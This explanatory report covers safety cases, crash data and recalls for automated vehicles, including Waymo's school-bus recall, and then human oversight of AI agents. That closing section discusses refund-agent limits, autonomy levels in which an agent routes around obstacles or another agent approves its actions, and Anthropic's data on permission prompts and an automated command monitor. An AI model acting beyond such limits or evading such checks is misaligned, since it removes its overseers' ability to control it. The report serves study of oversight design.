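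The fleet probably poses an unreasonable risk, because the danger is known, serious and avoidable, and the people exposed to it didn't choose it. But this is a judgement, and someone who cares more about the 80 prevented injuries could use the same test to defend the fleet.

The best argument for the average standard is that keeping the fleet off the road would mean 80 more injuries, but there are usually other choices. Suppose all the closed-lane crashes happen on freeways, where human drivers would cause 20 of their 100 injuries and the fleet would cause 8 of its 20. If the fleet stays off freeways and people drive those trips instead, the fleet causes 12 injuries and human drivers cause 20, for a total of 32, including one to a road worker.

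That is still 68% fewer injuries than with human drivers alone, and road workers are no worse off than before. But it is 12 more injuries than the unrestricted fleet would cause. California made a similar choice when it barred Waymo from freeways, though nobody knows the real numbers. A regulator who counts only total injuries should oppose such a ban, while one who thinks a new technology shouldn't make anybody's work much more dangerous should support it.

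Combining the standards seems better than choosing one. The UN rules require both the careful-driver level and no unreasonable risk (Gardner, 2026). Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 pairs a careful-driver test with an improvement in overall road safety. Favarò and colleagues also say it is necessary to consider both overall crash rates and whether behaviour in single events is acceptable.

None of this gives a developer a number to meet. Consumer Reports says comparing a vehicle with a hypothetical human driver is insufficient without objective ways to measure the comparison. The public may also want automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers. In the group's December 2024 survey, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and only 3% wanted looser standards.

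### Objections to company-written safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2020 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Tree diagrams may make this worse, because they present each claim as independent of the rest.

In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had missed the danger. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

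Waymo accepts that its own case could have the same problem. The case's columns for limitations and counter-arguments are meant to reduce it by making authors state the alternatives and explain why they rejected them. This should help, but an author can still choose objections that are easy to answer. Favarò and colleagues say that well-made arguments don't imply a good automated driving system (ADS). A list of launches that Waymo delayed or changed because of something it found through its safety case would be more convincing evidence.

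Philip Koopman, who led the writing of UL 4600, objects to companies setting their own targets because the company that wants to launch also decides what is safe enough. Waymo's answer is that nobody else has decided what is safe enough. Its *Safe to Deploy* says the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness, and Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on what to measure before they agree on minimums. That is a fair reason for Waymo to choose its own targets for now, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret. A company may worry that a published target will be used against it in a lawsuit the first time it misses one, but it could at least show its targets to regulators in confidence.

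The reviewers' limited independence is another weakness. The people who write Waymo's safety case didn't develop the methods it describes. Those who run the methods check the text for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias, but all these reviewers work for Waymo. Waymo says this arrangement balances outside best practice with inside knowledge, and an outsider would need months to understand the system. But insiders have careers at a company that wants to expand, which could bias their reviews.

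Outside assessors who depend on a developer's fees also have a reason to be lenient. Consumer Reports suggests either having NHTSA direct the evaluation or requiring independent experts to verify the system. It warns that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations".

### Where the UN rules stand

The UN rules make the safety case central to approval. The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted them on 24 June 2026 as two parallel texts with different legal effects.

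| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Position in early December 2026 | Governments can still object | Established in June |
| When it binds anyone | From late January 2027 at the earliest | When a country puts it into its own law |
| Who reviews the safety case | The type approval authority | An assessor chosen under national rules |

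Governments have six months from the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of the parties do, it takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. Some reports got this timing wrong, including UN News, which wrote in June that the rules would probably enter into force in roughly a month.

The global technical regulation (GTR) did not require that wait. The committee for the 1998 Agreement established it at the June session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

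Both texts require a safety case, credible tests, in-service monitoring and stored driving data, but they set few hard limits. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the draft GTR by the law firm Sidley, found general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no quantitative ones.

Manufacturers must also run a *safety management system*, which sets out who in the company is responsible for safety, how staff report hazards and how managers act on them. It has to cover development, production and the years after launch, with regular independent audits by people inside and outside the company. An auditor can discover that a company has no safety plan or ignores the one it has. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg, so even a brief audit would have found problems. But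 a company can follow good procedures and still build a car that fails to detect cones, so the rules also require a safety case.

Participating countries recognise each other's approvals under Regulation No. 185, according to Inside Global Tech, so much depends on the authority that reads the safety case first. When Switzerland asked about the text's requirements for authorities' competence, the British representative answered that they apply only to an authority granting an approval, according to the session report at GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer might be tempted to apply wherever it expects the least scrutiny.

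The authorities will also start without finished guidance, because the forum is due to adopt the guidance document in March 2027, about two months after the regulation could take effect. A British paper from September, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists requirements in the regulation that have no matching assessment provisions, and the reverse. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda for the meeting that begins in The Hague on 7 December includes how to assess a "competent and careful" driver.

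Japan has pointed out that safety cases are harder to make for *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the sensor data to choosing the manoeuvre. The pedestrian case above relies on separate evidence that the car detects people, tracks them and brakes. With a single model, engineers may be unable to separate these steps or find out after a crash which one failed. They can still test the whole car, but they need many more tests to cover the same situations. In its paper, Japan asks whether such systems need their own requirements.

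### The American position

The United States belongs to the 1998 Agreement, so only the GTR concerns it directly. Its delegation praised the draft in January 2026, and NHTSA then asked for public comment. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of an established GTR. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing. Supporting the text at the UN therefore didn't commit the United States to any particular rule.

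Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the GTR into its regulations. One legal obstacle is that federal vehicle standards have to be specific and objective, so that manufacturers can certify their own vehicles against them, and "free from unreasonable risk" is neither. China, by contrast, is basing a national regulation on the draft GTR, with more detailed provisions.

NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance instead. According to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, the agency will release the new guidance chapter by chapter to replace guidance from 2017. One proposed chapter covers safety cases. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand the agency's authority over automated vehicles and aim to replace the current mix of state rules with a federal framework.

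Consumer Reports wants any federal safety case to supplement the existing standards, because a company could otherwise use a broad argument about "overall safety" to avoid a specific rule. It also wants states to keep their powers, which matter a great deal for now, since a state agency took Waymo's driverless cars off California's freeways.

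## Recording events, reporting them and correcting faults

When a company approves a release, it is predicting how the cars will drive, and it can only find out whether it was right once they are in service. It needs records detailed enough to reveal faults, and it needs to report those faults to regulators. A repair can still miss part of the problem, as happened when Waymo tried to correct how its cars behaved around stopped school buses.

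### Three records of a crash

The *event data recorder* (EDR) in most new cars records how the car moved just before and after an impact. The *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD), which UN rules require, records whether the person or the system was in control. Engineers need the developer's own sensor logs to find out why the system acted as it did.

| Record | Main contents | What triggers it | How long it lasts |
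|---|---|---|---|
| EDR | Speed, braking, accelerator, seat belts, airbags, often steering | A speed change of at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or an airbag firing | Later crashes may overwrite it, unless an airbag fired |
| DSSAD | Date, time and reason for each switch of control, takeover request, emergency manoeuvre, fallback stop or severe failure | Each of those events, with or without a crash | New entries replace the oldest; German law sets six months, or three years after a crash |
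| Sensor logs | Camera, radar and lidar data, detected objects, predictions, planned paths, messages to remote staff | Mostly the company's choice | Mostly the company's choice; California requires at least the 30 seconds before a collision, kept for three years |

The DSSAD row follows UN Regulation No. 157, the older rules for level 3 motorway systems. UNECE's *DSSAD* (2025) is a version drafted by UN experts for the wider automated-driving rules, and its details are still changing. A UK paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives three options for recording what a car with no fallback user does after it leaves its operational design domain (ODD).

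American crash recorders have usually covered the five seconds before an impact, with two readings a second. A rule NHTSA issued in December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds with ten readings a second, but manufacturers have several years to comply.

The EDR's trigger works poorly for crashes with pedestrians. If a 2,200 kg car hits a 70 kg person at 40 km/h, the car slows by only about 1.2 km/h, far below the 8 km/h threshold. The UN rules also trigger recording when a device that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates, but a car without one may kill somebody and store nothing in its EDR.

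### Reconstructing one crash

Suppose a level 3 car travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) on a motorway hits a broken-down van in its lane. Investigators recover all three records.

| Seconds before impact | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | DSSAD | Takeover request for an unplanned event |
| 8 | Sensor log | Lidar detects a stationary van about 200 m ahead; the software places it on the hard shoulder |
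| 3 | DSSAD | Driver takes over by turning the wheel |
| 1 | EDR | Brake pedal pressed at 90 km/h |
| 0 | EDR and DSSAD | Impact at 65 km/h |

With only the EDR, investigators would probably conclude that an inattentive driver had braked too late. But the DSSAD entries show that the driver had been driving for only three seconds, and had taken control seven seconds after the takeover request, within the ten that Regulation No. 157 normally allows.

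Given the sensor log, most of the blame shifts to the system. The system had tracked the van for five seconds while it was still driving the car. When the driver took over, the van was about 72 metres away, and a car at that speed needs 63 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². The system could therefore have stopped in time by braking at any point before the handover. The driver, braking harder at 7 m/s², had about one second to notice the van and react.

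Even this depends on how accurate the clocks are. DSSAD times are only accurate to about a second, and if the driver had been in control for two seconds instead of three, almost no driver could have stopped in time. The UN crash-recorder rules also leave the date and time out of the EDR, so investigators have to match the two records using the DSSAD entry showing when the EDR was triggered.

### Who has to be told, and when

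In the United States, the main duty to report crashes comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. It applies when an automated driving system (ADS) or a level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash. Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash and had to send an update after ten. Since June 2025 they have had five days to report. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of level 2 crashes that had qualified only because a vehicle was towed, and set a $1,000 damage threshold for the monthly reports on minor ADS crashes.

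The Order needs periodic approval from the White House budget office because it imposes paperwork. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA asked for another three years and described the requirements as "streamlined", apparently referring to the 2025 changes.

| Rule | What companies report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order, serious crashes | Crashes in which, for example, someone dies or goes to hospital, a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deploys | Five days |
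| Standing General Order, other ADS crashes | Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly |
| California, test vehicles | Any collision causing damage, injury or death | Ten days |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles (2022 text) | Safety problems that the manufacturer has to remedy, plus a summary of performance | One month for a problem; yearly for the summary |

California also has a way to report bad driving that doesn't lead to a crash. Previously, an officer who pulled over an empty car had nobody to ticket. From July 2026, police can issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has to pass it to the California DMV within days.

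The European approach is broader still. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines *in-service monitoring* as collecting data, from the manufacturer and others, as evidence of how safely the system performs in the field. *In-service reporting* is the part the manufacturer sends to authorities. The 2026 UN rules take the same approach, and their draft guidance covers events short of a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one example is a car that fails to reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes. The drafters postponed a harder case, in which the car stops but someone runs into it because of where it stopped.

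### What narrower reporting saves and loses

The argument for lighter reporting requirements is that most reports cover minor crashes. Most of the crashes in the IIHS study were too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Writing up a scraped bumper takes time that staff could spend investigating something more serious, and a report due within a day tends to leave many details unknown.

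Minor crashes are common enough to reveal a change quickly. A fleet might normally have 2 injury crashes and 20 minor ones in a quarter, until a software fault doubles both. Four injury crashes wouldn't prove much, because a fleet with no new fault would have four or more in about 14% of quarters. Forty minor crashes would be almost conclusive, because chance alone would produce 40 or more in fewer than one in 10,000 quarters.

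Changing the threshold also makes it hard to compare crash counts from before and after the change. If a company's reported crashes fell by a third after June 2025, its cars might have improved, or it might have stopped reporting crashes that were cheap to repair. Raising the damage threshold is probably still reasonable for a company with thousands of cars, because its injury crashes add up fast, but for a company with 50 cars, minor crashes may be the only usable evidence. Outsiders would lose less information if companies had to publish a monthly count of crashes below the threshold, along with the miles driven, even without describing each crash.

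The bigger gap predates 2025. The Order covers crashes, so it doesn't require companies to report a car that drives past a stopped school bus and hits nobody.

### Getting hold of the data

A 2015 federal law makes EDR data the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. This helps a driver dispute a manufacturer's account of a crash, but it doesn't help a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi, because the robotaxi company owns the car. The law also doesn't cover logs that a car has already sent to its manufacturer.

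Benavides v. Tesla shows how much those logs can matter. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a level 2 system, drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 60 mph. Its driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a file of sensor data to Tesla and deleted its own copy. For years, Tesla told the families' lawyers that it couldn't find the file. A specialist hired by the lawyers eventually recovered traces of it from the car's computer, and Tesla then found its copy. Tesla's lawyer told the court that the company had been clumsy with the data but hadn't hidden it on purpose.

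In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on the driver. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

The jury gave the driver twice Tesla's share of the blame, so the verdict doesn't show that a level 2 driver can stop paying attention. The case shows that a detailed record can be useless for years if only the company being sued can retrieve it. Regulators can demand more than a private litigant can, but Cruise's incomplete disclosures after its 2023 crash delayed them too.

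The public usually sees much less than the regulator. After the crash with a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, NHTSA asked Waymo for documents and video. In the public copy of Waymo's response, the answers to several questions are blank. Companies have real secrets to protect, but a version with the software details removed would still let outsiders check the company's account of the crash.

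### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross the road. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm.

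NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency knew of one incident and no crash, but it thought earlier incidents were very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its bus cameras. The district's drivers hadn't reported anything, a district police official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The cameras had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November. In one, reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing. Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations.

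Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to a conflict between two sensible rules. The cars were supposed to wait for a stopped school bus, but also to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the way.

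Waymo's own monitoring detected an event on 22 September, possibly the Atlanta one, that the company later identified as the first from this cause. Engineers found the fault in October, and on 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The update reached the cars between 5 and 17 November, so the last car was repaired 56 days after the first known event.

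On 20 November the Austin school district told Waymo that there had been five violations since the company's letter of 5 November, sent as the update was starting to go out. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance (School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the memo). Four days later, in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked whether Waymo had paused or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025).

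Waymo kept operating its cars. It announced the recall on 5 December and said it thought the fix was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The filing covered 3,067 vehicles and listed 12 citations and no collisions. By then the district had recorded another violation, on 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the update.

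### Why one fix wasn't enough

By mid-January 2026, Austin's count had reached 24. The November update couldn't have removed the cause of the 12 January incident. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes that incident based on video.

An empty Waymo was coming towards a bus that was picking up students, and it was the first vehicle to stop. It sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it stood there.

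The car was right to stop, but it gave a single answer too much weight. Suppose its software was 95% sure that the signals were active, and that remote assistants get such questions wrong one time in 50. After one "No", there would still be about a 28% chance that the signals were active. A second "No" from someone else would cut that to under 1% if the two people's errors were independent, which they might not be if both saw the same poor picture. Waiting another minute would do very little harm by comparison.

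Other evidence also suggests more than one cause. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the August release, all dated 25 September or later, while Austin's cameras alone had caught 19 violations. Some tickets may not have reached Waymo yet. But Austin's count starts on 19 August, the day before the date of the faulty release, which Waymo didn't deploy widely until mid-September. Waymo's recall dealt with one way its software could decide to pass a bus, while NHTSA was investigating the act of passing a bus, whatever the reason.

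Talk 1370 reported that NTSB was investigating another Austin case, from 25 March, in which a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a *recall query*, which examines whether a recall remedy worked. The query, numbered RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the fix.

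The rate of incidents per mile could have fallen by 80% after the fix, and most of the incidents would still have come after it, because the fleet drove far more miles in that period. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, or roughly 18 million miles at two million a week. In the following year, schools were open for perhaps 37 weeks while the fleet grew to more than four million miles a week. At an average of three million a week, the fleet drove about 111 million miles in those 37 weeks.

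To settle this, we would need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked for that number in December 2025 in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with video, the cars' planned paths, any involvement of remote staff, and an explanation of each decision to pass. Neither that number nor the incident count is public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on the software fix and the new query, reports that the agency's filing marks the total as confidential.

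Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If the Austin cameras are still running and the claim is complete, this is good evidence of improvement. At the pace of autumn 2025, the district would have recorded about 30 violations in the 20 or so school weeks between the end of March and the start of November. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and most American school buses run without either. The incidents between December and March show that the November update wasn't adequate on its own.

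### Should the cars have stopped driving?

In his newsletter post *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what standard a company should use to decide whether to suspend operations once there is proof that its software is breaking the law. Waymo hasn't published such a standard. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the same day that one of its cars drove into floodwater in April 2026, and it worked on the repair afterwards. But after the school bus incidents, it kept the service running and repaired the software.

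A serious argument for that choice is that people who couldn't get a Waymo would mostly have gone by car, and human drivers often pass school buses illegally. Austin had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, so Waymo's 19 were about 0.3% of the total. Waymo's Safety Board looked at human violation rates before it decided on the recall. Whether 0.3% is good depends on Waymo's share of the traffic that meets school buses, which nobody has published.

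But Waymo had options between running normally and shutting down for eight hours a day. It could have routed cars away from streets with bus stops during those hours, put safety drivers in the Austin cars (Koopman's suggestion), or set every car to stay stopped near a school bus until the bus had left. Any of these would have meant fewer trips for a few weeks. In October the company knew that every car running the release had the same specific software fault around children, so a temporary restriction seems clearly better than waiting for the update.

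### Finding the cause when one network drives

Waymo could explain the August fault because its software produces intermediate results that engineers can read. They could see that a car had recognised the bus, judged that it was in the way, and moved for that reason. An end-to-end system, which does all of this in a single AI model, may not produce these intermediate results.

Japan's paper for the UN working group's October 2026 meeting in Sydney lists three problems, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary: limited visibility into how the system reaches decisions, difficulty reproducing its behaviour, and difficulty finding root causes after an accident. Japan proposes agreeing on the problems before anyone drafts amendments.

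Engineers can still experiment on such a model by replaying the recorded approach to the bus with the stop arm edited out, then with the flashing lights edited out, to see which change alters the car's behaviour. If removing the stop arm makes no difference in 200 replays, the model was probably not using it. Engineers learn from this what the model responded to, but not which part of it to repair, and retraining it on more school buses may change how it behaves in other situations.

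The replays also need the exact version of the model, its settings and the full sensor input. A company that overwrites old versions, or saves only compressed video, may be unable to reproduce the event. Retention rules for end-to-end systems would therefore have to cover the model as well as the data, since neither an EDR nor a DSSAD stores the model.

### Near misses as early warnings

*Lagging indicators*, such as crashes and injuries, measure harm that has already happened. *Leading indicators* measure events that tend to come before harm, such as near misses and hard braking. These events are far more frequent than crashes and injuries, so a developer can use them to compare two software releases after days instead of months.

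Two simple measures describe how close a car gets to the vehicle ahead. *Distance headway* is the gap between them. *Time to collision* is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car that is 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. The two can indicate different levels of risk. If a car follows five metres behind a lorry at the same speed, its time to collision is undefined because the gap isn't closing, but the car would be in danger if the lorry braked.

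In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of such indicators on recordings of ordinary American drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs gives the results as an *area under the curve*, which is the chance that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator would score 1. Distance headway scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832.

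These scores are good, but they don't mean that either indicator can predict a crash. An alarm that catches 80% of crashes and goes off in 20% of normal stretches of driving would score roughly 0.88. If one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, that alarm will produce about 20,000 false alarms for every crash. The indicators are more useful for comparing rates. If a new release spends twice as much time at very short headways as the old one, engineers can investigate before anyone gets hurt.

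The results also come from human drivers, and a computer's near misses may indicate a different level of risk. A person following very closely is often distracted, while a robotaxi may be that close because another car has just cut in, and it may already be braking. The Commission plans to test more datasets and field data. The most useful test would be whether fleets or software releases with more near misses later have more crashes, which requires data from several companies.

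Measures of distance and time also miss some of the most serious warnings. A car that illegally passes a school bus when no child is in the road has plenty of headway and no measurable time to collision, and the same is true of a car that enters an empty closed lane. In these cases, the leading indicator is how often the car breaks the rule, as a share of the times it could have.

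## Operating limits and human takeover for AI agents in software and business

Suppose an online shop gets 1,000 refund requests a day and wants an AI agent to handle them. The agent reads each customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether to pay, sends any refund and writes back. Like a robotaxi company, the shop has to decide where the agent may act alone, how staff will notice when it exceeds those limits, and what happens then.

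### Operating limits for a refund agent

The limits below are for this imaginary agent, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Attribute | Limit | Detector | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Read orders and delivery records; write only to the order, refund and email tools | Access rights on the agent's login | The other system refuses, and the agent passes the case to staff |
| Size of refund | $50, and never more than the customer paid | The payment system compares the refund with the order | Hold the refund until a person approves it |
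| Running totals | $100 per customer per month; $3,000 an hour for all copies of the agent together | Counters in the payment system | Stop all refunds and alert a manager |
| Customer type | Personal accounts at least 30 days old, with no legal threat or bank dispute | The account record, plus a language model that looks for legal threats | Pass the case to a specialist |
| Reversible acts | Adding a note, creating a return label, putting an order on hold | A list of permitted actions | Undo the act and try again |
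| Irreversible acts | Sending money or email, after a ten-minute delay; never deleting a record | The same list, with a timer | Cancel during the delay; after that, alert a person |
| Meaning of the request | Refund only the item the customer complained about | A second model compares the message with the proposed refund | Ask the customer |

The shop can check several of these limits more reliably than a car can check the rain. The payment system has the exact amount of each refund and can refuse one over the limit before any money moves. The access rights apply regardless of what the agent is trying to do.

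The shop needs all three money limits. With only the $50 limit, one customer could make twenty claims for $49 each. A monthly cap per customer would limit that, but someone could still open a hundred accounts. The hourly cap limits losses from both multiple accounts and faults. If the agent normally pays out about $1,000 an hour and a bug makes it pay $25 every second, it will reach the cap in two minutes.

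The last row is the weakest because only a person or another model can judge what a message means. No row covers whether the customer is lying about a broken kettle. The shop can't detect a lie, but it can cap how much money it loses to one, which is a crude substitute like California's freeway ban.

### Operational design domains beyond driving

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed operational design domains (ODDs) for AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to assess its risk in all of them at once. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than using a single test for every type of vehicle.

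Khlaaf's ODD has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm could arise, protected characteristics such as disability or language, and the assets at stake. Assessors list the hazards that arise when these categories interact. An assessor of the refund agent might then ask whether it refuses more claims from people writing in a second language, a question that isn't in the table above. But the categories are meant for writing risk assessments, and don't produce limits that software can check while the agent is running.

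Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, come closer to that for agents built on language models. They define the ODD as a certified set of states of the world, covering physical conditions, sensing, authorisation, social norms, and context such as time of day. Within the ODD, the agent has an "autonomy envelope" that sets its level of autonomy, the actions and tools it may use, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. If conditions get worse, the envelope can only shrink. For example, during a wave of fraud, the shop might let the agent propose refunds but not send them.

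Bensalem and colleagues also argue that no single check can be enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. The shop can check a proposed refund against its policy before looking anything up. It has to read the order to learn whether the customer has already had a refund, and watch the payment to learn whether it went through. If each check has a 99% chance of working, given that the earlier ones worked, the chance that all three work is 0.99³, or about 97%. On 1,000 refunds a day, that leaves about 30 without a guarantee, although most of those may still be correct. To get down to one a day, each check would have to be about 99.97% reliable. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating such probabilities from agents' records as an open problem.

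Their worked example is a robot that visits patients' rooms, which is more like a car than a refund agent is. Lighting and obstacles don't matter for the shop, but authorisation matters a great deal. Khlaaf's categories seem better for deciding which limits belong in the table, and the autonomy envelope seems better for enforcing them.

Developers could also derive limits from past records, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes for safety-critical AI. The shop could look at which kinds of refund have caused trouble. But its old records describe customers who were writing to a person, and some customers will behave differently once they know a machine is deciding.

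### Levels of autonomy for agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. The level is a design choice, so the same model with the same tools could operate at any level. The last two columns apply these levels to the refund agent.

| Level | User's role | At the shop | Who has to notice a bad refund |
|---|---|---|---|
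| 1 | Operator | Staff decide each case and use the agent for lookups and drafts | Staff |
| 2 | Collaborator | Staff and agent share the work, and staff can take over | Staff |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the case and asks staff for advice | Unclear: staff can pause it, but mostly respond to its questions |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action needs sign-off | The agent, since it has to recognise when to ask |
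| 5 | Observer | Staff can read the log and press an emergency off-switch | Nobody, until someone reads the log |

SAE International's driving levels specify who drives, who watches the road, and who acts when something fails. Feng and colleagues' levels for AI agents cover the first of these well but leave gaps in the other two. Their level 4 works only if the agent can tell which actions are consequential, which they say may be difficult.

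The gap is widest at level 5. A level 4 car has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, so its passenger can safely fall asleep. When Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent meets an obstacle, it keeps trying solutions or changes its approach to avoid the obstacle. The observer doesn't have to do anything, but is the only person who can stop the agent. The "user" may be another AI agent, so a business could have an AI agent, rather than a person, approve every action.

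*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for what the organisation allows it to do. Reviewers first rate capability, which caps the permitted level, and then lower that level until the risk is acceptable. The paper criticises levels modelled on driving automation for mixing capability with permission. This criticism seems to fit those adaptations better than SAE's original levels, which describe a feature's design and leave permission to regulators.

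Their middle level, "eyes on", lets an agent act if a person approves the action, if the action is reversible, or if the harm can be limited in some other way. They count a change to code under version control as reversible, but not a command to a chemical plant. At the next level, "mind on", people set the goals and constraints but don't approve individual steps, even irreversible ones. They say no agent should have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to answer for. This puts responsibility on the organisation more firmly than Feng and colleagues do, but it leaves open which employee should have noticed a bad refund.

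A $20 refund is irreversible in practice, but it risks little money. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) has a level that fits it better, in which agents carry out "reversible or low-risk actions under policy and budget". The same agent would work one level lower on a $400 refund, preparing it for a person to approve. Unlike a driving feature, which has one level and one ODD, an agent needs a level for each kind of action and may switch levels several times in one conversation.

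AI agents also have no equivalent of SAE's standard for driving automation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several competing scales. At level 3, the AI is an equal collaborator in one scale, while the user is a consultant in Feng and colleagues' scale. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) adds a scale from 0 to 5 for agents that work with data. It attributes the success of the driving levels to their explicit division of responsibility, which has been the hardest part to copy in scales for agents.

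### How people supervise agents in practice

The largest published data set comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a coding agent called Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. New users let Claude Code run without asking for any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it about 750 times, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

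Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be partly true, but only 32% of interruptions in a large sample supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. If the 32% applies to experienced users, they supplied context or a correction in about 3% of turns, and nobody knows how many turns needed it.

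The study also found that only 0.8% of agents' actions on Anthropic's developer platform appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the activity there was software engineering, where people can undo many mistakes. Every refund the shop's agent sends is irreversible, so the low average doesn't mean the shop's risk is low.

Users accept nearly all the permission prompts they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the figure at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. These rates don't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 were harmless.

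To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. "Auto mode", in which an automated check replaces most of the prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

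The people caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

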